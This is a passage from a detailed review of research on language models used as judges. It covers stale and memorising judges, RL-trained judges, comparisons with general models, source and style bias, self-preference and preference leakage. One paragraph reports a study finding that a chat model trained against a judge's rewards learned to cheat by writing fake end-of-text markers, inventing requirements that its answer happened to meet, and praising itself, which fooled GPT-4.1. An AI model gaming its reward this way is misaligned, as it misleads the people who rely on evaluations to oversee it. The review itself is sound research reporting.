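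FutureProof is the gap between two accuracies, so it improves, or moves closer to zero, whenever the higher one falls. It moved closer to zero for all three judges, but for Ministral-8B this was only because the updated judge got 1.1 points worse on weak models' answers. For Mistral-24B, lower accuracy on those answers accounts for 1.7 points of the 2.4-point change.

These results come from DPO with a setting that keeps the judge closer to its starting point. With the setting used for the original training, the update lowered the accuracy of Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on strong models' answers by 1.7 and 3.0 points. Only Llama-3.1-8B clearly benefited from an update, with either setting. A longer update, or one that mixes old and new answers, might work better, but the study tested neither.

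### New questions

New questions lowered the judges' scores more than answers from new models did. Singh and colleagues tested each judge on questions from its training data and on questions it had never seen. The answers were new in both cases and came from the same group of models as the judge's training answers. On the maths problems, 17 of the 18 judges scored 2 to 10 points lower on the unseen questions, and the other scored 0.6 points higher. Mistral-24B, when trained on strong models' answers with the combined method, fell the most, from 81.31% to 71.14%. On the exam questions, scores fell by about 1 to 4.5 points.

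Harder problems can't explain this, because the untrained base models' scores on the two sets of maths problems differed by less than 2 points. The trained judges had probably memorised something about the problems. Every training pair includes a correct solution, so a judge that has memorised that the answer to a problem is 42 can look for 42 in a new response, as other judges do with a reference answer, without checking the reasoning.

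Memorization may also explain why updating the judges helped so little. When judging strong models' answers to maths problems from the training data, the updated Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B scored about 3 points higher than their stale versions. On unseen problems they gained less than a point, so the extra training apparently taught them mostly about the problems it contained.

This effect is useful for a fixed set of test questions, and Singh and colleagues recommend training a judge on the questions it will assess. That doesn't help when users can ask anything, and the effect also means that a judge's score on familiar questions overstates how well it will do in use. A judge in use often faces new questions and new models together. The stale judges scored 5.6 to 11.7 points lower on strong models' answers to unseen maths problems than on weak models' answers to problems from their training.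 The untrained base models scored only 3 to 5 points lower on the same comparison.

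## What judge training adds to the models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the fine-tuned judges described so far were built on base models that wrote at most a short explanation before giving a verdict. Many general models since 2025 reason at length before they answer, and on JudgeBench two of them beat every fine-tuned judge without any training in judging. Judge training could still teach a model things it can't work out by reasoning, such as what a particular group of readers prefers.

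### Training a model that already reasons

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained two judges from Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model that can answer directly or after reasoning. The pairs of answers came from a public collection of responses by many models, and gpt-oss-120b, a larger open reasoning model from OpenAI, chose the better answer in each pair. One judge learned to output only the verdict. The other also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and was then trained further with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b.

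| Qwen3-8B | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.0 | 94.8 |

Training added about 10 points whether or not the judge reasoned. It also helped more than reasoning did, since the trained judge that gave only a verdict beat the untrained one that reasoned.

However, gpt-oss-120b produced the verdicts used in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from imitating its preferences, such as for long answers with headings.

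Another experiment by the team, on scoring single answers, suggests that imitation matters. They measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b's scores using Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect. Without fine-tuning or reasoning, Qwen3-14B reached 41.7, which rose to 60.9 when it was given a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each question. So agreement was low partly because the untrained model lacked gpt-oss-120b's scoring criteria, although a rubric can also contain facts that help with the question. Fine-tuning raised agreement to 87.8 without the rubrics and 89.7 with them.

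gpt-oss-120b also makes mistakes. In tests by Norman and colleagues, its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.687. For a judge that always picks one of two answers, with the better answer in each position equally often, accuracy is (1 + κ)/2, or about 84% here. A judge that copied gpt-oss-120b perfectly would get about one in six of those pairs wrong, yet it would score 100% in a test that uses gpt-oss-120b's verdicts as the ground truth.

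Such shared mistakes became a problem when Liu and colleagues used their judges to train a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, by rewarding the answers that the judge preferred. With the verdict-only judge, the chat model learned to write answers that judge preferred, while gpt-oss-120b's ratings of them fell. With the reasoning judge, gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose, but only because the chat model had learned to cheat by writing fake end-of-text markers, inventing extra requirements that its answer happened to meet, and praising itself. These tricks also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where the small Llama model scored 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%.

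### Rewarding correct verdicts

Many newer judges learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each of the judge's verdicts and rewards the correct ones. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters this way, using the 100,000 pairs from JudgeLM with GPT-4's scores as the labels.

JudgeLRM reasons about the two answers and then gives each a score from 1 to 10. It earns 1 point for correctly formatted output and 2 for putting the answers in the right order, and loses 1.5 for getting the order wrong. It earns another point if both scores match GPT-4's exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and the scores differ from GPT-4's by no more than 2 in total. It earns a further 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

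Suppose GPT-4 gave the answers 8 and 5, and the judge assesses the pair four times:

| Judge's scores | Format | Order | Closeness | Gap | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 | +0.82 |
| 7 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 | +0.60 |
| 9 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | +0.28 |
| 5 and 7 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.70 |

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), calculates the advantage in the last column. It subtracts the group's mean reward, here 2.675, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, here 1.87. Training then makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The program doesn't assess the reasoning itself, so any reasoning that leads to good scores becomes more common.

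Chen and colleagues also trained the same two models on JudgeLM's data with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the labels.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test (GPT-4's labels) | PandaLM's test (human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 72.29 | 68.50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised | 83.58 | 70.57 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 83.72 | 77.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 76.85 | 63.96 |
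| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 82.00 | 73.57 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 83.74 | 78.28 |

On JudgeLM's in-domain test, reinforcement learning was at most 1.7 points better than supervised training. On PandaLM's test, which uses human-labeled pairs from another project, it was 7.1 points better for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. Supervised training may teach a judge more of GPT-4's particular habits, which don't help it match human judgments.

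Chen and colleagues write that the 3B judge surpasses GPT-4, but they took GPT-4's score of 66.47% from an earlier paper. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 reason first, it scored 77.08% on PandaLM's test, almost the same as the 3B judge. The claim that the 7B judge beats DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, is true for F1, which combines precision and recall. But DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the human labels slightly more often, at 78.67%.

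Without the reward's points for closeness and gap, the 7B judge's agreement on PandaLM's test fell to 75.78%. A small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens left agreement unchanged but lowered F1 by almost 4 points.

### Trained judges beside general ones

JudgeLRM did much worse in a later comparison. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested general and fine-tuned judges on pairs from four benchmarks. Its version of JudgeBench has 620 pairs, as many as the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs combined. RewardBench is a widely used set of 2,985 pairs, RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects subtle differences in content, and PPE contains 16,038 preferences in several languages. The table shows the accuracy of some of the judges.

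| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 57.66 | 78.81 | 65.69 | 38.14 |
| JudgeLRM-7B, trained from it | 55.84 | 76.28 | 66.54 | 37.80 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B (trained) | 63.39 | 89.15 | 75.33 | 40.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 63.06 | 84.46 | 73.55 | 41.67 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B (trained) | 63.06 | 90.52 | 74.64 | 41.71 |
| Skywork Critic 70B (trained) | 65.81 | 90.45 | 74.50 | 40.49 |
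| DeepSeek-R1 70B (general, reasoning) | 67.08 | 89.87 | 85.17 | 42.89 |
| JudgePanel 14B (trained) | 74.45 | 91.33 | 87.54 | 45.61 |

JudgeLRM-7B had gained 14 points on PandaLM's test, but here it was slightly worse than its base model on three of the four benchmarks. Text length may be part of the reason, since Chen and colleagues limited training prompts to 1,024 tokens, and two typical JudgeBench answers together exceed that even without the question.

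Qian and colleagues conclude that specialised judges do not consistently beat general models. DeepSeek-R1 70B, a Llama model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, beat all the earlier trained judges on every benchmark except RewardBench. The two trained 70B judges were 6 points ahead of Llama 3.3 on RewardBench, but at most 3 points ahead on the other benchmarks. RewardBench may generally overstate how well trained judges perform. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) left some judges out of the RewardBench comparison in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* because of data leaks.

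The conclusion also depends on how contradictory verdicts are counted. Qian and colleagues measured consistent accuracy for some of the judges. By that measure, the trained judge Skywork Critic beat the general model DeepSeek-R1 70B on three of the four benchmarks, by 54.7% to 53.0% on JudgeBench, 88.9% to 85.9% on RewardBench and 35.1% to 34.7% on PPE. Only the RewardBench lead is large enough to mean much, and DeepSeek-R1 70B was still far ahead on RM-Bench, by 79.1% to 65.5%. However, Skywork Critic kept its verdict more often on JudgeBench and RewardBench when the answers changed places, which ordinary accuracy doesn't reward.

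Qian and colleagues' own judge, JudgePanel, did best on all four benchmarks. To train it, they had several strong models discuss 20,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and kept about 8,500 discussions whose final verdict matched the human one. They trained Qwen3-14B on these to write every speaker's part in a discussion, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

On RM-Bench, this raised its accuracy from 72.25% to 87.54%. Training on the verdicts alone reached 76.26%, training on the discussions reached 83.77%, and reinforcement learning added the rest. About a quarter of the gain therefore came from seeing correct verdicts, and about half came from learning to write out a discussion. A reasoning model may not need to be taught to do this, since DeepSeek-R1 70B scored 85.17% with no training in judging, although it is five times as large as the trained model.

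### Checking single answers

Two other studies from 2026 are sometimes relevant to choosing a judge, but neither used pairwise comparison. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) gave judges one text at a time and asked for one of two verdicts, such as whether or not the text could harm a company's brand. For one of the eight datasets, the judges instead decided whether two short statements meant the same thing. Each of the five specialised models did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model.

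Four of the five were safety filters, built to flag harmful content rather than to apply any criterion a user might write. The fifth, Prometheus 2, beat Qwen2.5 7B on only one of the eight datasets, where the task was to spot personal information. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that it did poorly because it had to give a two-way verdict, which it hadn't been trained to do, or because it had no reference answers. This is a good reason not to use Prometheus 2 for yes-or-no checks, but it doesn't show how well the model compares two answers in its usual format.

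*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 general models with up to 14 billion parameters and no fine-tuned judges. The models marked single answers as correct or incorrect and could see a reference answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 was right 89.55% of the time when it could write only ten tokens, and 87.17% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.5 points here, but raised it by 5 points in Liu and colleagues' pairwise test.

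The reference probably explains much of the difference, because a judge with one can often just compare the final results. Reasoning helped most of the models on questions that needed common sense. Qwen3-4B rose from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

Phi-4 was good at checking answers but came ninth at scoring conversations from MT-Bench. Its scores there had a correlation of only 0.21 with those of two much larger models, compared with 0.57 for Phi-4-Reasoning, which came first. Someone who has an answer key may therefore need neither judge training nor long reasoning, but Phi-4's skill at checking answers is little evidence that it can choose well between two open-ended answers.

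### Learning what reviewers like

Training may be most useful in a field with its own standards, where a general model doesn't know what experts value. *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research ideas from papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. A language model rewrote each idea in the same four parts: aim, main advance, methods and experiments. The judge then chose between two ideas on related topics, and its choice counted as correct if that idea's paper had the higher reviewer scores.

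The team trained two Qwen2.5 models on 15,000 pairs. A larger Qwen model was given the right verdicts and wrote the reasoning for the two models to imitate. The table gives accuracy on 269 pairs of papers that were not in the training data.

| Judge | Overall rating | Contribution | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 51.4 | 49.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 71.4 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
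| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 50.6 | 59.8 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 75.5 | 70.1 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.9 | 61.5 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1 | 70.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 71.3 | 81.4 |

The 7B model did no better than chance before training, and training made it a useful judge. It beat GPT-4o, a much stronger general model from 2024, by 16 points on the overall rating, so the training taught it something GPT-4o lacked. The best general models of 2025 had no training on reviews but scored about 10 points higher still on overall rating and soundness. On contribution, which means how useful an idea is for later work, they matched the trained judges.

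GPT-5 may understand research better. But the papers and their reviews were public, so the newer models' training data may also have included some of them. Papers submitted after those models' training ended would make a fairer test.

### The general models of 2026

JudgeBench and RewardBench now give different impressions of how far general models have come. These are kappas from Norman and colleagues' tests:

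| General model | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.687 | 0.880 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.782 | 0.871 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.879 |

The last five models score almost the same on RewardBench but clearly differ on JudgeBench. The comparisons of trained and general judges in this section use the original RewardBench rather than its harder successor, RewardBench 2.

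On the original RewardBench, good trained judges are nearly as accurate as the best general models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa corresponds to an accuracy of about 95%, compared with 91.3% for JudgePanel and 92.7% for RISE-Judge, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained by Yu and colleagues. The gap is much wider on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa corresponds to about 94%, and GPT-6 later reached 93.1% in the JEV study, while JudgePanel scored 74.5%. JudgePanel's test included the pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are somewhat harder, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points. A 14-billion-parameter model probably lacks some of the knowledge that the questions require.

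The newest general model isn't always the best judge, though. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 21 general models and deliberately excluded trained judges. Each pair consisted of two conversations about the same document, one of which had a single flaw. The judge had to pick the better conversation, find the turn with the flaw and name the type of flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first. Claude Opus 4.7 came eleventh, behind the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none of four rewritten prompts raised it to the level of its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

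GPT-5.5 came second, but it had also written and checked the conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first whichever model wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, did worse on JudgeBench pairs it had written itself, probably because they contained its real mistakes, whereas in RankJudge the model adds a flaw on request.

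### Better than which model?

A claim that a trained judge beats general models can be based on a comparison with its own base model, a general model of the same size, or the strongest general model available. These comparisons often give different results, and papers do not always distinguish between them.

Only a comparison with the base model shows what judge training added. In *Praetor*, Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 947,000 examples of judgments. Its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders, rose from 25.6% to 49.1%. Much of that gain came from greater consistency, as the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders rose from 42.5% to 74.6%. Estimated accuracy averaged over both orders rose only from about 54% to 62%. The training data included every pair in both orders. When the team trained without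 the swapped copies, average consistency across six tests fell from 82.2% to 74.1%.

A large gain over the base model can just mean that the base model was bad. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Prometheus 2 7B scored 27 points higher on JudgeBench than Mistral, its base model. In Leng and colleagues' tests, it scored 35.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B, a general model of about the same size, scored 35.4% without any judge training. For someone who can only run a small model, the comparison with Llama is more useful than the one with the base model. Praetor scored almost 14 points higher than Llama.

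Yu and colleagues compare RISE-Judge's 92.7% on RewardBench with 87.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained the judge from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, the version without chat training, so the 5.7-point difference is a lead over a general model of equal size, which is easy to confuse with a gain over the judge's own starting point. They also trained the chat version directly, using only direct preference optimisation, and it reached 91.8%, a gain of 4.8 points over its starting point.

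The comparison with the strongest general model matters to anyone who wants the most accurate verdict and can pay for it, but this comparison also goes out of date fastest. In 2025, Praetor matched GPT-4o mini on JudgeBench, and RISE-Judge beat GPT-4o by 6 points on RewardBench. A year later, Norman and colleagues tested 21 general models on both benchmarks, and GPT-4o ranked eighteenth on each.

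## Comparing two texts from different sources

When two answers come from different systems, a judge can gain accuracy by recognising which system wrote each one. Suppose system A wrote the better answer in 70% of its pairs with system B. A judge that recognises A's style and always picks A's answer is right on 70% of those pairs without assessing the quality of either answer. JudgeBench avoids this problem because both answers in each pair come from the same model.

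Accuracy alone does not show whether a judge is following style. If A wrote the better answer in 70% of pairs, a judge that always picks A for its style would be right 70% of the time. A judge that compares the quality of the answers might also be right 70% of the time, whichever system wrote the better one, but it would pick A in only 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If B improved until it wrote the better answer in 60% of pairs, the judge that compares quality would still be right 70% of the time, while the one that follows style would still pick A every time and its accuracy would fall to 40%.

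### An audit of emotion descriptions

In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this problem in EmoPrefer, a dataset for training and testing judges. Each example has a video clip and two descriptions of the emotions in it, written by two different AI systems. A human annotator chose the more accurate description or called the two equal. Without ties, the second version of the dataset has 1,625 pairs of descriptions from seven systems, whose win rates ranged from 32% to 79%.

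The team trained three simple statistical models, called probes, without giving them the videos or the text of the descriptions. One probe received only the identities of the systems that had written the two descriptions, another received only the descriptions' lengths, and the third received both. The team compared the probes with two fine-tuned judges. Qwen2.5-7B received the descriptions, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B also received the audio and frames from the video. The team tested each of them only on pairs left out of its training.

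The score is weighted F1, which is close to accuracy but gives less credit for always choosing the same position:

WAF = 100 × Σ (n_c / N) × 2P_cR_c / (P_c + R_c)

Here c is the position of the winning text (first or second), and n_c is how many of the N pairs position c won. P_c is how often the judge is right when it picks position c, and R_c is the share of position c's wins that the judge identifies. The first description won 1,000 of the 1,625 pairs, so a judge that always picked it would be right 61.5% of the time but score only 46.9.

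In the table, the "favoured" source is whichever of the two systems won more often in the training data.

| Judge | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Pairs the favoured source lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: lengths only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Probe: sources only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Probe: lengths and sources | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, fine-tuned | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
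| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untrained | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, untrained | 64.9 | 62.5 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, untrained | 55.7 | 54.3 | 44.7 |

The score was 65.5 when only the sources were known and 66.5 when the descriptions were read. With this many pairs, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Seeing and hearing the clip added almost nothing, which is odd for a test of emotion recognition.

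The judges were not told which system had written each description, but a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs could identify the system from the text 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Yang and colleagues also checked what the probes relied on. When they shuffled the sources before training, the sources-only probe's score fell to 47.3. When they swapped the two sources at test time, the combined probe changed 45% of its decisions, compared with 32% when they swapped the lengths.

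Those experiments explain the probes' score, but the judges may have reached the same score for a different reason. The 552 pairs that the favoured source lost provide better evidence about the judges. Guessing would score about 50 on these pairs, but the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 20.4 because it picked the favoured source in 80% of them.

Qwen2.5-Omni is the most informative case because the team tested it both before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it picked the favoured source in 64% of the pairs that source lost and about 79% of the pairs it won. After fine-tuning, the figures were 73% and about 87%. The 79% and 87% are estimates that treat WAF as accuracy. Training therefore made the judge pick the favoured source more often, whether that source won or lost. The gap between won and lost pairs, which is the only sign that the judge could tell a good description from a bad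 one, stayed at about 14 or 15 points. Its score still rose because the favoured source wins two thirds of the pairs.

Yang and colleagues also trained a text judge whose scores could not correlate with length or the source's win rate, and it fell to 50.5. This constraint may be too strict, because a system can win often by writing better descriptions, and the scores would then reflect less of that quality as well as less of the style.

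JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained on pairs of answers from different models. Such pairs resemble the ones a judge sees when comparing chatbots, but they also teach it which model usually wins, and that is easier to learn than how to check an answer. Prometheus 2 could not learn which model usually wins from its training pairs, because GPT-4 wrote both answers in each. It could still be biased towards some sources. The untrained models in the table were not trained on the annotators' choices, yet they also leaned towards the sources the annotators favoured, presumably because they favour some of the same styles.

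EmoPrefer is probably an extreme case. Its seven systems are unusually easy to recognise, only one person labelled each pair, and the fine-tuned judges were small. Stronger judges may rely less on the source.

### The same judges on both kinds of pair

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 judges on same-source and mixed-source pairs. The questions were about images, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy for some of the judges, separately for short and long answers.

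| Judge | Short, same source | Short, mixed | Long, same source | Long, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 46.0 | 52.5 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| Unified Reward (trained from it) | 55.5 | 64.3 | 50.7 | 56.2 |
| R1-Reward (trained) | 51.2 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 57.7 | 80.8 | 58.8 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5, thinking (general) | 56.8 | 67.7 | 58.5 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | 73.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

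All 20 judges did better on mixed pairs than on same-source pairs when the answers were short, and 14 did when they were long. Unified Reward improved on its base model by 9 to 12 points on mixed pairs and by 6 to 10 on same-source pairs, so its training helped with both. But Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer general model of similar size, scored 16 points higher than Unified Reward on short mixed pairs and only 2 points higher on short same-source pairs.

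Pairs of answers from different models may be easier to judge because the answers differ more in quality, or because some of the models were right more often and have a recognisable style. Accuracy on correct and incorrect answers doesn't separate these explanations, but testing a probe given only the source of each answer would.

### Self-preference

A judge can favour its own text when comparing it with someone else's, which is called self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more.

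But a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a win rate cannot separate bias from ability. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used questions with checkable answers in maths, general knowledge and programming. Eleven general models compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

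Strong models were usually right when they preferred their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths answer and only one of the two answers was right, its own was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own in 86% of the maths pairs and 73% of the knowledge pairs. Weaker models chose their own answer less often in such pairs, although their answers were wrong more often.

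A judge might make that mistake simply because it can't solve the problem, in which case it would accept a wrong answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

Δ = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

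In both cases, the alternative is the same better answer. These are four of their results, as average probabilities in per cent:

| Judge and task | Picks its own | Picks the other model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

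GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries about half the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries even more often, so the first rate alone is not evidence that it favours its own writing. Across 37,448 comparisons, controlling for how often a judge chose other models' inferior answers accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. Some large models still favoured their own answers, although the table's two results for 70-billion-parameter models are based on fewer than 60 questions each.

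The findings held when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. This makes it less likely that the remaining self-preference comes from the judge accepting its own kind of mistake as correct, as probably happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on JudgeBench. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped inconsistently and sometimes made the Qwen models worse.

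Both studies tested general models. People would rarely compare Prometheus 2's own answers with another chatbot's, so for a fine-tuned judge, bias towards its own text matters less than bias towards text from related models, such as its base model or the model that wrote its training data.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges related to the model that produced a competitor's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, giving each large model a "student". The large models then judged the students against each other.

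If GPT-4o's student does better when GPT-4o judges than when Gemini judges, and Gemini's student does better when Gemini judges, something other than quality is affecting the verdicts. For students *i* and *j*, the leakage score is:

PLS = ½ × [(WR(i,i) − AVG(i,j)) / AVG(i,j) + (WR(j,j) − AVG(j,i)) / AVG(j,i)]

WR(i,j) is the win rate that student *i* gets from the teacher of student *j*, and AVG(i,j) is the mean of WR(i,i) and WR(i,j). If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, each student's average is 50%. The win rate from its own teacher is 10 points above that average, so the score is 10/50, or 20%.

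With Mistral-7B as the student model, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If the two students are evenly matched, this means each wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is. The effect did not appear for GPT-4o and Llama, where the score was −0.1%.

The closeness of the relationship mattered:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
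|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The training method also affected the score, which fell to 5.2% when the student learned from the large model's preferences between pairs of answers instead of imitating its answers.

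The judges could not reliably identify their own students' texts, though a small trained classifier picked the right student 82.4% of the time. A judge can therefore favour a familiar style without recognising its source. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The leakage score shows that two judges disagree in a particular direction, but not which of them is wrong. To find out which, the team used human-labeled pairs in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the related model's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Vicuna and Alpaca are also among the six models in MT-Bench, so this bias may affect GPT-4's results as a judge there.

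The judges in these experiments were general models, so the results apply to Prometheus only by analogy. Prometheus 2 learned from answers and feedback that GPT-4 wrote. Li and colleagues count a judge trained on another model's outputs as related to that model, but they tested the reverse case, in which the model that wrote the training data had learned from the judge.

The effect may be weaker in Prometheus 2 because GPT-4 wrote both answers in each of its training pairs, so no pair favoured GPT-4's style over another. The labels also came from the scores that GPT-4 was prompted to write answers for. JudgeLM and PandaLM, by contrast, were trained on scores or verdicts that GPT models gave to answers by different systems, so any favouritism towards related systems could have entered the labels directly.

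Even so, Prometheus 2 learned what a good answer looks like from GPT-4's best answers. A chatbot trained on GPT-4's answers will probably resemble those examples more than an equally good chatbot with another style. The reference answer could add to any resulting bias, since GPT-4 always wrote it during training. Someone who uses Prometheus 2 to compare a GPT model with a rival should not let a GPT model write the reference. The judge's base models come from Mistral AI, so comparisons that include a Mistral model call for the same caution.

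### Answers in different languages

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Prometheus 2 and other judges on comparing answers in different languages. They took 11,478 exam questions that exist in English and 14 other languages and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. In the mixed pairs, one answer was in English and the other was not. They instructed the judges to ignore the language.

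The team measured a judge's preference for English as its accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. Accuracies of 80% and 60%, for example, would give a preference of 20 points. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse, a general multilingual model, still favoured English almost every time. M-Prometheus, a multilingual judge from the Prometheus line, almost always favoured the language of the question. Prometheus 2 favoured English with some languages and not with others.

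Fine-tuning models as judges therefore did not remove the bias but may have changed its direction. M-Prometheus was the most accurate open model in English but lost more of its lead in other languages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the Prometheus models were trained only on same-language pairs. When both answers were in the same language, the weakest open judge was always either Prometheus 2 or Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model.

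Some of Prometheus 2's errors may also come from the test's answer format. Judges had to reply with only "1" or "2", but Prometheus 2 was trained to write feedback first and then answer "A" or "B".

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a judge favours English because English text is more predictable to it. They found only a modest link, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in two answers' unpredictability and the judge's preference. Language still made a difference when the answers were equally predictable, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

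### Labels that name the author

Sometimes the prompt includes the source of each text, so the judge does not have to infer it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added false labels to 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. For example, they might label the first text as written by a human and the second as written by a language model. They then swapped the labels and measured how much more often each judge picked the first text when it had the "human" label.

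All six judges were general models, and each favoured the text labelled "human". GPT-4o shifted by 6 percentage points on the factual answers and 16 on the stories, while Gemma 3 27B shifted by 45 points on the stories. The judges mentioned these labels in their written reasons in at most 2% of cases, so reading a judge's explanation is a poor way to find out whether a label affected it.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. The only labels were "your own selection" and "another language model". The models wrote no stories, so no judge could recognise a writing style.

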